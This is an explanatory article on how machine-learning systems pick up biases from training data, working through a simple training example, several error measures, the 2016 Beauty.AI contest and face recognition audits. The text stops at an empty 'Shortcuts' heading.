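# Learned bias in machine-learning systems, and why it resists removal

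## What it means for a machine to learn a bias

In machine learning, a program works out from examples how to sort, score or predict new cases. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) mentions job applications, mortgages, insurance claims and bail decisions among its uses. Many of the training examples are records of what people have done, written or decided. Software fitted to such records tends to reproduce the preferences in them, including preferences that no engineer chose. A learned bias is a systematic tendency, acquired from training data, to treat one kind of input differently from another when the task does not justify the difference. In the 2016 Beauty.AI contest, for instance, a "robot jury" chose winners who were almost all light-skinned.

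Suppose a photography club wants a program that marks pictures out of ten. A programmer could write the rules by hand, including one such as "subtract two points if the picture is dark". Anyone who opens the program can find that line, ask the programmer the reason for it, and delete it. Or the club could collect pictures that its members have already marked and have an algorithm search for a formula that gives roughly the same marks. As Scantamburlo and colleagues explain, designers who work this way choose the properties that describe each item, the possible answers and the family of formulas to search, but the algorithm finds the formula. That formula may still mark dark pictures two points below bright ones, but nobody wrote the penalty, and the only explanation for it lies in the members' marks.

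### Training, step by step

Training is the search for that formula. It starts from inputs, the numbers that describe each example. Here, each picture has two inputs, brightness (1 for bright, 0 for dark) and sharpness (1 for sharp, 0 for blurred). Each picture also has a label, the answer attached to a training example, which here is the members' mark. Three pictures are enough to show the procedure: a bright but blurred one marked 2, a dark but sharp one marked 6, and a bright and sharp one marked 8.

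The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, or parameters:

mark = A × brightness + B × sharpness

A and B both begin at zero, so at first the model gives every picture a zero. The loss measures how bad that is, and training tries to reduce it. It is usually the average error over all training examples. Here it is the average of the squared errors, (2² + 6² + 8²) / 3, or about 34.7.

The algorithm next calculates how steeply the loss would fall if A rose a little, does the same for B, and moves each number in proportion to its slope. At the start, the slope is 6.7 for A and 9.3 for B. Multiplying both by a step size of 0.3 gives A = 2.0 and B = 2.8, and the loss drops to 6.8. The algorithm then repeats the calculation from these values.

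| Round | A (brightness) | B (sharpness) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 34.7 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| After many rounds | 2.0 | 6.0 | 0 |

The finished scorer gives a bright picture two points more than an equally sharp dark one. Whether this is a learned bias depends on the task. The extra points are a bias if the club wants to reward sharp focus, but they are part of a correct prediction if it wants to predict what its members would say.

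The procedure does not distinguish between those two situations. Scantamburlo and colleagues stress that classifiers rely on correlations between inputs and labels and contain no account of causes. A model can therefore learn any regularity in the marks that lowers the loss. Testing gives limited protection. Engineers normally hold back some labelled examples and check the model on them. A good result is evidence that the model will do well later, provided the later cases come from the same kind of source. But if the same members marked the held-back pictures, a scorer that adds points for brightness will do better on the test than one that does not.

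### Why there is no line to delete

An engineer can find the preference in a two-parameter formula and remove it by setting A to zero. Large image and language models have millions or billions of parameters, and an image model receives the colour values of individual pixels instead of a single number for brightness. It is usually a neural network, a formula built in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using its own parameters, and passes a new list to the next layer. A preference for bright pictures then results from many parameters acting together. Most of those parameters also help the network detect edges, shapes or textures, so changing them to remove the preference changes other results too.

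The lists of numbers (vectors) that pass between a model's layers are its internal representations of an input. A word's representation is usually called an embedding. Training gives similar embeddings to words that people use in similar contexts, such as "doctor" and "surgeon", and one can measure how close any two embeddings are. A bias can therefore exist inside a model before the model makes any decision about a person. If the embedding of "doctor" is closer to "male" than to "female", every later layer that uses the embedding receives that association along with the word's meaning.

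### Three meanings of "bias"

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, observed that some people use "bias" as a neutral description and others as an accusation, which makes it harder to discuss when anyone should respond. The word has at least three meanings that need to be separated.

Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that let a learner generalise beyond its examples. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. He gave the classic argument that learning is impossible without it. Waters and Honenberger (2025) explain why in *AI biases as asymmetries*. Many different rules agree with any finite set of examples, so the examples alone give no reason to prefer one of them. A rule that merely repeats the examples makes no prediction about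 a new case. The learner therefore needs some other basis for choosing a rule, such as knowledge of the subject or a preference for simple rules.

Suppose items have three yes-or-no properties, which gives eight possible items, and a learner has seen the correct yes-or-no answer for five of them. Each of the other three could be a yes or a no, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules fit the five known answers. For any one of the unseen items, four of those rules give yes and four give no. Without further assumptions, the learner can do no better on that item than guess at random.

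The assumption can also be wrong. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) describes a learner that can fit only straight lines, y = Ax + B, when the true relationship is y = x². The best line through the points at x = 0, 1 and 2 is y = 2x − 1/3, which is never off by more than two thirds at those points. At x = 3 it predicts about 5.7, but the true value is 9. More data will not fix this, because no choice of A and B makes a line curve. Mitchell's argument establishes that a learner needs some inductive bias, but it doesn't justify any particular one. As Waters and Honenberger point out, at least one of the rules that fit all the examples will get every new case wrong.

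Statistical bias is the systematic error of an estimate, meaning the average value a method would give over many repetitions minus the true value. A kitchen scale that reads 20 grams too heavy every time has a statistical bias of 20 grams. A scale whose readings scatter evenly around the true weight has no bias, even if each reading is far off. Statisticians sometimes prefer a biased method because it can have a smaller average squared error, which equals the bias squared plus the variance, a measure of scatter. An unbiased method with a variance of 9 has an average squared error of 9, while a method that is 1 too high on average and has a variance of 4 has an average squared error of 5.

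Social bias means treating groups of people differently without justification, and it is what most people mean when they call software biased. The *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2023) ties it to protected attributes, which are characteristics such as race, gender or age on which a decision should not or must not depend. Unlike the other two meanings, this one includes a moral judgement, which cannot be derived from calculations on the model alone.

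A clinic that predicts which patients will miss their appointments can have any of these biases without the others. Suppose its model assumes that the chance of a missed appointment rises linearly with distance from the clinic. If the assumption is true and the clinic uses the predictions to offer lifts, the model has only an inductive bias. If a software fault then lowers every patient's predicted chance by five percentage points, the predictions have a statistical bias. The clinic expects more people than come and some staff sit idle, but no group of patients suffers for it. Now suppose the fault is fixed and the clinic double-books the patients most likely to miss their appointments. People from a poor district without a bus line miss more appointments, and the model predicts this correctly, so those who do come wait longest. The estimates have no statistical bias, but the clinic treats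 these patients unfairly. A receptionist's written rule to double-book everyone from that district would do the same harm without any learning, and so without inductive bias.

The three kinds of bias can occur separately, but one can also cause another. *How to Shift Bias* shows that, for a simple learner, a strong and correct inductive bias minimizes statistical bias, while a strong and incorrect one maximizes it. If the resulting errors fall mainly on one group, they may also amount to social bias. Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, examines the disputed claim that algorithms themselves cannot be biased, and traces how a merely statistical bias can lead to a morally important one. But Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, surveyed uses of the term and concluded that a bias in the process of building a model may or may not affect the bias of the finished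 model, and that the effect is sometimes good.

### Why a difference between groups is not yet a wrong

A finding that a model treats groups differently therefore needs further inquiry. Waters and Honenberger give the example of a model that predicts the risk of prostate cancer and raises more false alarms for men than for women. Men have prostates, and a model that evened out the alarms would be worse for everybody. It is likewise acceptable for a language model's embedding of "prostate" to lie closer to "male" than to "female". They judge the parallel association between "male" and "doctor" unacceptable, although the distances between embeddings would show the same sort of pattern. Whether an association is acceptable depends on what the words refer to and what people will use the model for.

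Under one proposal, a difference can be objectionable because it makes the model less accurate about something it should represent, distributes benefits or burdens unfairly, or breaks a valid standard of reasoning. A difference can be unfair even when the model is accurate. A model fitted to decades of loan records may accurately describe who repaid under a financial system that discriminated against some borrowers, and a bank that lends by its predictions would perpetuate the effects of that discrimination. Someone who defends a difference between groups therefore has to show that the difference is real and that the decision may properly depend on it.

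### Counting errors

Much of the argument about social bias concerns mistakes, and there are several ways to count them. Many classifiers compute a score for each case and then compare it with a cut-off, as Scantamburlo and colleagues describe. Lowering the cut-off flags more of the people who should be flagged and also more of those who should not. Suppose a system picks out benefit claims for investigation, and that among 100 claimants in one group it produces these results:

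| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should be flagged | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Should not be flagged | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The group's base rate, the share of its members to whom the predicted label truly applies, is 20%. The system misses five people and wrongly flags ten. Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that investigates such systems, and the City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) define three measures that divide the number of people wrongly flagged, here ten, by different totals.

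| Measure | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Of the people who should not be flagged, what share are? | 10 / 80 = 12.5% |
| False discovery rate | Of the people who are flagged, what share should not have been? | 10 / 25 = 40% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group is wrongly flagged? | 10 / 100 = 10% |

The first two measures are easy to confuse. If an official reports a false positive rate of 12.5%, listeners may think that seven out of eight flagged claimants had done something wrong, when the true figure is three out of five. An auditor looks for bias by making one such table for each group and comparing the results. Different measures can show different groups faring worse, as happened with Amsterdam's welfare model.

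The three measures also differ in how much an auditor has to find out. An auditor can calculate the false discovery rate from the outcomes for flagged people, whom investigators will check anyway, but the false positive rate also requires knowing which unflagged people were innocent. All three measures suit decisions that burden the person flagged. Where a flag brings help, such as a grant, the City of Amsterdam advises looking at the people the system wrongly fails to flag.

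Every figure in the table also depends on someone's decision about who "should be flagged". The handbook therefore has readers ask whether they trust the labels before they choose a measure of error. Suppose that caseworkers had judged this group too harshly, and that five of the fifteen flags counted as correct were for people who did nothing wrong. The real false discovery rate would then be 60%, and the real false positive rate nearly 18%, but an audit that used the caseworkers' labels would still report 40% and 12.5%.

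## The Beauty.AI contest of 2016

Beauty.AI was an online beauty contest in which software ranked the contestants. Youth Laboratories, a company based in Russia and Hong Kong that developed tools for studying ageing and facial skin, ran it twice. Anyone could enter by taking a selfie in a mobile app, without make-up, glasses or a beard. Programmers could submit algorithms for the "robot jury" that scored the pictures. The first contest ended in January 2016 with three algorithms on the jury. The second opened that April and had five. Nearly all of its 44 winners, announced in August, were white.

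The organisers had advertised the jury as impartial. In Cosmetics Business' *The first international beauty contest judged by robots* (2016), Alexey Shevtsov, a co-founder of Youth Laboratories, hoped to attract people who wanted "an impartial perception of their beauty". In Digital Trends' *How a beauty contest judged by robots* (2016), Anastasia Georgievskaya, the project's manager, called the contest fairer than ordinary beauty contests because people of every age could take part. The launch announcement, *Second Beauty Contest, Where Humans Are Judged by Robots Beauty.AI 2.0 Launches* (2016), offered $1,500 to winners aged 20–29 and 60 or over, and $1,000 to each of three teams of programmers. The company also had a product to promote. According to Business Insider India's *Here are the winners of the first beauty contest judged by AI* (2016), it mainly sold RYNKL, a wrinkle-scoring app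 that was part of the jury and that some plastic surgery providers had licensed.

### The five judges

Each judge measured one aspect of a face. The Next Web's *The first AI-judged beauty contest taught us one thing* (2016) lists them:

| Judge | What it scored |
|---|---|
| RYNKL | Wrinkles, relative to the entrant's age group |
| PIMPL | Pimples and pigmentation |
| MADIS | Similarity to models of the same racial group |
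| Symmetry Master | Symmetry of the face |
| AntiAgeist | Difference between real age and perceived age |

MADIS compared a face with the average face in a database of models and actors from the entrant's demographic group, and with the features that made those people distinctive, according to Business Insider India. CEW's *Are you ready to let a robot judge your looks?*, an account of a talk by Georgievskaya, gave the number of models and actors as 905. AntiAgeist came from Insilico Medicine, a drug-discovery company whose chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, was also chief science officer of Youth Laboratories. It used neural networks to estimate how old a person looked, then compared that estimate with the person's real age, according to Runway Live's *New robot AntiAgeist to help judge Beauty.AI 2.0* (2016). One 18-year-old woman scored very well because the software estimated her age as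 13.

It is uncertain how much of the jury's behaviour was learned. Motherboard's *Why An AI-Judged Beauty Contest Picked Nearly All White Winners* (2016) reported that all the algorithms used deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers, but it counted only three judges. Youth Laboratories' own statement, *Beauty.AI 3.0 Postponed Due to Ethical Concerns* (2016), attributes deep learning to "several" of the five. PIMPL may have been an exception, since Digital Trends quoted a description of it as "advanced blob detection". A blob detector finds patches that differ from the area around them, and programmers often write its rules by hand. If PIMPL's rules were written by hand, a preference for light skin in its scores would be a social bias but not a learned one.

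None of the judges measured beauty directly, which would have been difficult. *Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?* (2017) describes networks trained on a database of celebrity photographs labelled for 40 features, including "attractive". A simple network was right about eyeglasses 93% of the time and about youth 78% of the time, but never did better than 52% for "attractive". A larger network that had already learned from a million everyday images reached 76%. Youth Laboratories instead scored traits that it took to be signs of beauty. The contest still relied on human judgement, because people had decided that smooth skin, symmetry and looking young for one's age should count. MADIS also depended on the choices of the agencies and film-makers who had picked the models and actors.

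### How skin colour could affect the scores

Motherboard reported that the algorithms did not evaluate skin colour, which is hard to reconcile with other accounts. Cosmetics Business had listed skin colour and ethnicity among the parameters for the first contest, and on the second jury PIMPL scored pigmentation and MADIS took account of race. A judge not instructed to consider skin colour could also respond to it through its training data or the quality of the photograph. The company's staff admitted problems with the wrinkle data and dim photographs. Any effect of skin colour through PIMPL, MADIS or AntiAgeist is inferred from how those judges worked.

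Konstantin Kiselev, the chief technology officer, told Motherboard that the wrinkle database had "a lot more white people than, say, Indian people" and that the algorithm was possibly biased as a result. Georgievskaya similarly suggested that software trained on few Indian faces may not learn to measure their wrinkles properly, in a 2016 article from the Indian newspaper Mint, reprinted by Government Technology as *Artificial Intelligence Update*. Neither gave an error rate for any group. A gap in the training data makes errors more likely, but it doesn't determine whom they help. RYNKL would have marked dark-skinned people down if it mistook shadows on their skin for wrinkles, and favoured them if it missed their wrinkles.

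The problem with dim photographs more clearly worked against dark-skinned entrants. Zhavoronkov told Motherboard that the algorithms sometimes discarded selfies of dark-skinned people if the lighting was too poor. Those entrants could not win, however well the judges would have scored them. Motherboard compared this with the history of camera film, which manufacturers originally designed to work best with white skin. Zhavoronkov did not say how many selfies the contest lost in this way, so the loss could have been anything from a handful of entries to a large part of a small group.

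The "pigmentation" that PIMPL assessed was probably spots rather than overall skin tone, since Youth Laboratories described its apps as tracking wrinkles, pimples and dark spots. Its programmers still had to decide how much contrast makes a spot. If they based this on pictures of light skin, PIMPL might have counted healthy but uneven colouring on darker skin as blemishes, though nobody at the company said that this happened.

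Georgievskaya told Mint that MADIS compared entrants with models "within their own ethnic groups", not with white models. Mint objected that the choice of models can itself be biased. India's film industry favours fair skin, so a dark-skinned Indian might look less "model-like" than a lighter-skinned one even in a comparison among Indians. Comparing entrants this way would keep the software from marking Indians down for not looking European, but it would carry over the industry's preferences among Indians.

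Comparison within groups can also be uneven if some groups have few models. An average of a few faces keeps more of their individual quirks, so a new face tends to lie further from it. If the faces in a group vary around their true average with variance v, the expected squared distance from a new face to the average of n reference faces is v × (1 + 1/n), which is 1.01v for 90 reference faces and 1.25v for four. The 905 models and actors would average about 90 for each combination of sex and five age groups, and a racial group that supplied 5% of them would have four or five in each. If MADIS compared these distances directly between groups, people from the smallest groups would have lost marks for that reason alone. It is unclear whether MADIS corrected for this.

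AntiAgeist may have had a problem like RYNKL's. Zhavoronkov acknowledged in the Youth Laboratories statement that Aging.AI, a related health project, predicted age poorly for older people because its training data contained too few of them. Too few dark-skinned faces could have harmed AntiAgeist's estimates in the same way, although he did not say so. Using five judges would not necessarily have cancelled such errors, because judges trained on the same incomplete data can make the same mistakes. Motherboard reported that the algorithms had learned from open databases that researchers share.

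### The winners and the entrants

Reports agree that there were 44 winners but disagree about their race. Government Technology counted 37 white winners, six Asian winners and one with dark skin. Quartz's *When artificial intelligence judges a beauty contest, white people win* counted 36 white winners. Motherboard described all the winners as white except for six Asians, but added that one finalist had visibly dark skin. Taken literally, this means that the dark-skinned winner was one of the six and that 38 winners were white. Privacy International's *AI-judged beauty contest picks disproportionate number of white winners* reads it that way, but it summarizes Motherboard's article and so is not independent. The Next Web, by contrast, called this winner black, and Newser's *Robots Judge Beauty Contest, Get Called Racist* (2016) mentioned her separately from the Asian winners, placing her in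 the women's 40–49 group.

The organisers chose the 44 winners from more than one ranking. TechSpot reported five male and five female winners from each of five age groups, which would make 50, so some groups may have had too few suitable entries. *Beauty.AI 1.0 Announces the First Humans Judged by a Robot Jury* (2016) describes that difficulty among the over-50s in the first contest.

The number of entrants is even less certain. Riley, in *An AI Beauty Contest Proves More Racist Than Human One*, put it at more than 3,000, *Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?* at over 7,000, and CEW at 12,000. Government Technology put it above 60,000, and Motherboard, Quartz and TechSpot at 600,000 or more. The best figure is probably Youth Laboratories' own, over 6,000, because the company ran the app and held the entries. Business Insider India and Digital Trends also used it.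 The two largest figures may be the result of adding one or two zeros by mistake. Many of the 6,000 may not have been new, since the organisers automatically enrolled everyone from the first contest, which by their own count had over 5,000 participants.

Kiselev told Motherboard that 75% of entrants were European and white, 7% came from India and 1% from Africa. Motherboard concluded that the algorithms had passed over 40,000 Indians and 9,000 Africans, although 1% of 600,000 entrants is only 6,000. If there were 6,000 entrants, the same percentages would give about 420 people from India and 60 from Africa.

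### Could the list have come about by chance?

Georgievskaya told Cosmetics Business that mostly Europeans won mainly because few people from some ethnic groups had entered. Quartz argued that the make-up of the entrants shouldn't matter, since the software processes them only as arrangements of pixels. Quartz is right about individual scores, which should not depend on who else enters. But a group with few entrants will tend to have few winners even when every score is fair. The list of winners is therefore evidence against the jury only to the extent that its ethnic make-up differs from that of the entrants by more than chance would readily explain.

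On Kiselev's percentages, a jury whose choices had nothing to do with race would pick on average 33 white winners, three from India and 0.4 from Africa. The actual numbers would vary around these averages. If each of the 44 places is treated as a separate draw with a 75% chance of going to a white entrant, the probability of exactly k white winners is

C(44, k) × 0.75^k × 0.25^(44 − k)

where C(44, k) is the number of ways to choose which k places they fill. Adding up the probabilities from k = 37 to k = 44 gives about 11%. The answer is sensitive to the dispute about who the winners were:

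| White winners | Count given by | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | Quartz | 19% |
| 37 | Government Technology | 11% |
| 38 | Motherboard, read literally | 5% |

The absence of African winners is not evidence of bias. An even-handed jury would have a 99% chance of giving each of the 44 places to someone from elsewhere, so it would choose no African entrant 64% of the time (0.99^44). For India the corresponding figure is 4% (0.93^44), which looks more suspicious, but it applies only if none of the six Asian winners was Indian. Motherboard implied that none was, but didn't give the winners' nationalities. The figure for India is also the most striking of several comparisons, and the more comparisons one makes, the more likely it is that one of them will look unusual by chance.

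Georgievskaya gave Mint different percentages, saying that 1.3% of entrants were Black, 2% Indian and 6% Asian. With those shares, an unbiased jury would choose no Indian winner 41% of the time and no Black winner 56% of the time. If everyone else was white, white entrants made up about 91% of the field and would have won 40 places on average, more than any reported count of white winners. Asian entrants would have won between two and three places and in fact won about six. On these figures, the list of winners is no sign that the jury favoured white people over everyone else. Digital Trends named India among the five countries that sent the most entries, which fits Kiselev's 7% better than her 2% but does not establish which figure is right.

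A list this short also can't show that the jury was fair. Suppose 75% of entrants were white, and an entrant who was not white had half a white entrant's chance of winning. The white share of the winners would then average 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.125), or about 86%, which is 38 of the 44. The chance of exactly 37 white winners would be 16% with this biased jury and 6% with a fair one. A count of 37 therefore favours the biased jury by less than three to one, even though the assumed bias is severe.

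All these calculations simplify the contest. The organisers grouped entrants by age and sex and chose winners from each group, and the racial make-up of the groups may have differed. A group with 50 entrants would have filled its five places from a much smaller field than a group with 1,000. The percentages also reflect where people came from more than what they looked like, since a dark-skinned entrant could be American, Brazilian or French. And if the software had already discarded some dim selfies, the judges did not see every entrant.

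The organisers could have run a much better test by comparing the scores they already had for all 6,000 entrants by group, separately for each judge. With about 420 Indian and 4,500 white entrants, a gap in average score of only a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) would be about twice its standard error, enough to suggest a real difference. The comparison would also have indicated whether the problem lay with RYNKL, PIMPL or another judge. Someone would still have had to check by eye whether some groups really had more wrinkles. The makers' own account of their wrinkle data and discarded selfies does not establish how much either changed the result, but without that test it is stronger evidence of a problem than the list of winners.

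### Postponement and Diversity.AI

The first complaints were about taste. Contestants wrote that they could find more attractive people in a shopping mall. Zhavoronkov told Business Insider India in late August that he disagreed with some of the robot judges but that "in general it turned out to be good". In September the Guardian reporter Sam Levin drew attention to the lack of dark-skinned winners, and the story spread around the world. The organisers received hundreds of critical emails, and warning letters from partners and from companies that people had linked to the contest by mistake.

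On 17 September Youth Laboratories postponed the third contest, which it had planned for October. Its staff did not agree on what had gone wrong. Kiselev said the accusations were "not justified", but he credited the press with pointing out a major issue in machine learning. Shevtsov maintained that Beauty.AI had not discriminated against anyone. He said that the team had taken precautions and that one official partner, Imagene Labs of Singapore, specialised in analysing Asian faces. Georgievskaya said that the organisers themselves disagreed with the results and had never expected people to take them seriously. That is a little hard to reconcile with the cash prizes, the talk of impartiality, and her prediction in April that people would one day use robots "to distinguish right from wrong".

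The company promised that a task force would write guidelines against discrimination by AI before the next contest. The task force became Diversity.AI. Its website, *A think tank for inclusive Artificial Intelligence*, stated the lesson of Beauty.AI and Aging.AI more directly than the company had in September: groups that are under-represented in training data "are left out or may be subject to higher error rates". Diversity.AI planned to develop tests for racial, gender, age and ethnic bias in AI systems, and to publish open data on minorities for developers to train with. The website listed meetups as "To be announced".

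Its first research project used neural networks to predict the race and sex of executives and board members at 500 of the world's largest companies, and compared the results with the population of each company's home country. The abstract presents this as a way to produce unbiased reports by "eliminating the human factor". But a network that predicts race from photographs can have the same gaps in its training data as one that counts wrinkles. If it recognised some groups less reliably than others, it would misstate the diversity of any company that employed them. The website did not report a test of the five Beauty.AI judges.

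The organisers later promised that the contest would return and would not be racist this time. They seem not to have published a list of winners from a third contest, and *Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?* noted that by late 2017 Beauty.AI no longer offered to evaluate anyone's beauty. So the makers never publicly showed that more varied data would have changed their jury's choices. Georgievskaya stayed in the field, and Microsoft's *Beyond skin deep* (2026) describes her as the founder and chief executive of Haut.AI, which applies AI to skincare. Personal Care Insights' *Artificial intelligence warning* (2023) reported that Haut.AI and a partner, Novigo, released a study that year of how AI in the skincare industry adopts human biases.

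## How skewed samples and human labels produce a biased scorer

Beauty.AI's makers blamed its results on a wrinkle database with few Indian faces and on the loss of selfies taken in poor light. Both are faults in the sample, but data can also bias a model in other ways. These cause different errors, and collecting more data doesn't fix some of them.

| Route from data to bias | Resulting error | Data that would help |
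|---|---|---|
| Too few examples of a group | The model fits the majority and fails the minority | More examples of the minority |
| Labels that record past judgements | Predictions repeat the judges' prejudices | Better labels, not more of the same |
| Shortcuts | The model fails where an easy clue and the right answer part company | Examples in which they do |
| Amplification | Outputs are more skewed than the data | Data that make the harder cases recognisable |
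| Feedback | Mistakes never come to light | Cases that the system would not have chosen |

### Too few examples of one group

Take a scorer with a single adjustable number, c, which it gives to everybody. Group A supplies 95% of the training examples and has a true value of 1. Group B supplies 5% and has a true value of 0. The loss is

0.95 × (c − 1)² + 0.05 × c²

and its slope, 2 × (c − 0.95), is zero at c = 0.95. That leaves a squared error of 0.0025 for group A and 0.9025 for group B, which is 361 times as large. The average is only 0.0475. Training has worked as intended, since no other value of c gives a lower average.

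Ten times as much data in the same proportions would give the same result. With equal numbers from each group, c would be 0.5 and both groups would have an error of 0.25. But if 95% of the people being scored still belong to group A, the average error would be five times what it was with the original sample. Balancing the sample only shifts error from one group to the other, because the model has one number for both groups. With a separate number for each group, both errors could fall to zero.

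When large models do poorly on small groups, the cause is more often unreliable estimates from too few examples than a shortage of parameters. The Beauty.AI judge MADIS may have had this problem with racial groups that had few human models in its data. Adding examples of the small group directly reduces this error.

Developers can easily miss such failures. In The Guardian's *A beauty contest was judged by AI* (2016), the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler gave the example of an algorithm biased against Native Americans, who are about 2% of the US population. If it got all of them wrong and everyone else right, its makers could still report 98% accuracy. Counting errors by group would expose a total failure like this but could miss a smaller one, because a random test set of 1,000 people contains only about 20 Native Americans. An algorithm that gets 10% of Native Americans wrong would have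 a 12% chance (0.9^20) of making no mistakes on those 20.

### Face recognition: Gender Shades and after

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, compared error rates by group in software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The test used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Microsoft's software was 93.7% accurate overall but misclassified 20.8% of the darker-skinned women. IBM's and Face++'s each misclassified more than a third of them. None of the three misclassified more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men.

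More varied data seems to have helped a great deal here. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* attributes Microsoft's rapid improvement to balancing its training data. In a 2019 follow-up audit, Raji and Buolamwini found that the company's error rate for darker-skinned women was 1.5%.

Face recognition, unlike guessing gender, decides whether two photographs show the same person. A network turns each photograph into a representation, and the system reports a match if the two representations are similar enough to pass a cut-off. A false positive is a match between two different people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests such software from companies around the world. In 2019 NIST found that false positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. Rates of missed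 matches usually differed by less than a factor of three.

Face recognition has since become much more accurate, but large gaps between demographic groups remain. The Federation of American Scientists analysed NIST's March 2025 results and found that the ten best systems, on average, falsely matched West Africans about 23 times as often as Eastern Europeans. The rate was 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for those aged 20 to 35. The top system falsely matched about one pair in 15,000 among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, and one in 50 among West African women over 65. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported that the gaps persisted in NIST's September 2026 results.

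Ratios this large can come from fairly modest differences inside the model. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false positives vary when similarity scores are higher for one group than for another, which can happen if the training data contained too few people from that group. In an extreme example from the Federation of American Scientists, a network whose training pictures included only one Black person would probably associate dark skin with that individual, and would not learn the features that tell Black people apart. It would then give different Black people similar representations.

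Raising a system's cut-off can reduce false matches for everyone while widening the relative gap between groups. In a simplified example, the scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve in each group, and the cut-off is four standard deviations above group A's average. About one pair in 32,000 will pass by mistake. If group B's scores are one standard deviation higher, the same cut-off is only three standard deviations above its average, and one pair in 740 will pass, which is 43 times the rate for group A. Raising the cut-off by another standard deviation reduces the rates to one in 3.5 million for group A and one in 32,000 for group B, but the ratio between them grows to 110.

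There is good evidence that training data contributes to the gaps. Software from East Asian developers tends to do better on East Asian faces than Western software does, and Grother (2026) showed in *Face Recognition* that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates for Chinese people. But the Federation of American Scientists also cites experiments in which balanced data still gave unequal errors, and a few in which less balanced data gave fairer results. Even when groups are equal in number, their images can differ. One public dataset has as many Asian and Indian faces as white and African ones, but the Asian and Indian faces fill more of the frame. Companies rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the current gaps it explains.

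Some of the measured gap may also come from the test itself. NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for race, and cameras and record-keeping differ between countries. If an office files one person's photographs under two names, a correct match between them counts as a false positive. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the Federation that the racial gap in practice was a factor of about 1.5, but he has an interest in a low figure and gave no data that others could check.

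When police search a database, the number of false matches also depends on how many photographs it holds. Grother, who works at NIST, estimates that number by multiplying the false match rate for a single comparison by the number of photographs. If a group has 20,000 photographs in the database and a false match rate of one in 100,000, a search for one of its members will produce 0.2 false matches on average, or 200 over 1,000 searches. For a group with 80,000 photographs and a rate of one in ten million, the figures are 0.008 and 8.

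NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) compares three search algorithms. One gave false alarms about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for European women, and another about 19 times as often for West African women. For the third, the ratio never exceeded three. These ratios may partly reflect the makeup of the database, which held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and only 10,675 West African women. If false matches occur only within a group and rise in proportion to its size, equal numbers would lower the 200 to about 60 and raise the 19 to about 50.

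Britain's National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) avoided this problem by using a balanced database, with about 30,000 photographs for each sex in each of three ethnic groups. It tested the Cognitec software that British police use to search their national database. At a cut-off of 0.8, searches for people who were not in the test database wrongly returned a candidate 0.04% of the time for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people (0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women). Only 60 Black women took part, each photographed several times, so the 9.9% is less certain than it would be if each search had used a different woman. A cut-off of 0.9 eliminated the false positives, but the software then found the right person in only 87% of searches for Black people who were in the database, compared with 91% for White people and 98% for Asian people.

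Officers check the candidates by eye before acting on them, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that test. The government has also bought replacement software from the French company Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test reports settings with no significant variation between groups. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, across a range of cut-offs, the new software found every correct match and made no false ones in any group. A gap as large as the one in the Cognitec software is therefore avoidable, at least on test photographs, which are usually clearer than pictures from security cameras.

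Other companies have made uneven progress. The Federation of American Scientists compared successive versions of eight companies' programs and found that Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing had reduced their relative gaps by race, sex and age, while SenseTime's gaps had grown. In a related field, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that disparities were falling among the newest programs that estimate age from a face.

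### Labels that record past judgements

A sample can represent every group fairly and still teach a model the wrong thing, if the people who labelled it were prejudiced. Imagine teachers who take five points off any essay written in a regional dialect. An essay that deserves 70 gets 65 on average, and individual marks scatter around that with a standard deviation of 10. A model that learns the average from n such essays has an expected squared error, measured against the deserved mark, of

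5² + 10²/n

With 100 essays this is 26, and with 10,000 it is 25.01. More data removes the random scatter but not the teachers' prejudice, so the model reproduces the teachers' scoring more exactly. Adding dialect essays until they are half of the sample would not help either, because the teachers would score each new one five points too low as well.

In the late 1970s, a staff member at St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a program to imitate the panel that chose which applicants to interview, then refined it until it agreed with the panel at least 90% of the time. The program marked down women and people with non-European names. Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found the school guilty of discrimination in 1988. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988) reported that as many as 60 applicants a year may have been denied an interview because of their sex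 or race. People had worked out the program's rules, but a learning algorithm trained on the panel's decisions would also have been fitted to match them.

Better labels can come from a source free of the judges' prejudice, such as students' later performance, or from markers who cannot see the feature that others penalise. The same remedy applies when a label is only a proxy for what people want to know, as when a hospital model learned to predict patients' costs instead of their needs. Amsterdam's welfare model also depended on labels from past investigations.

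### Shortcuts

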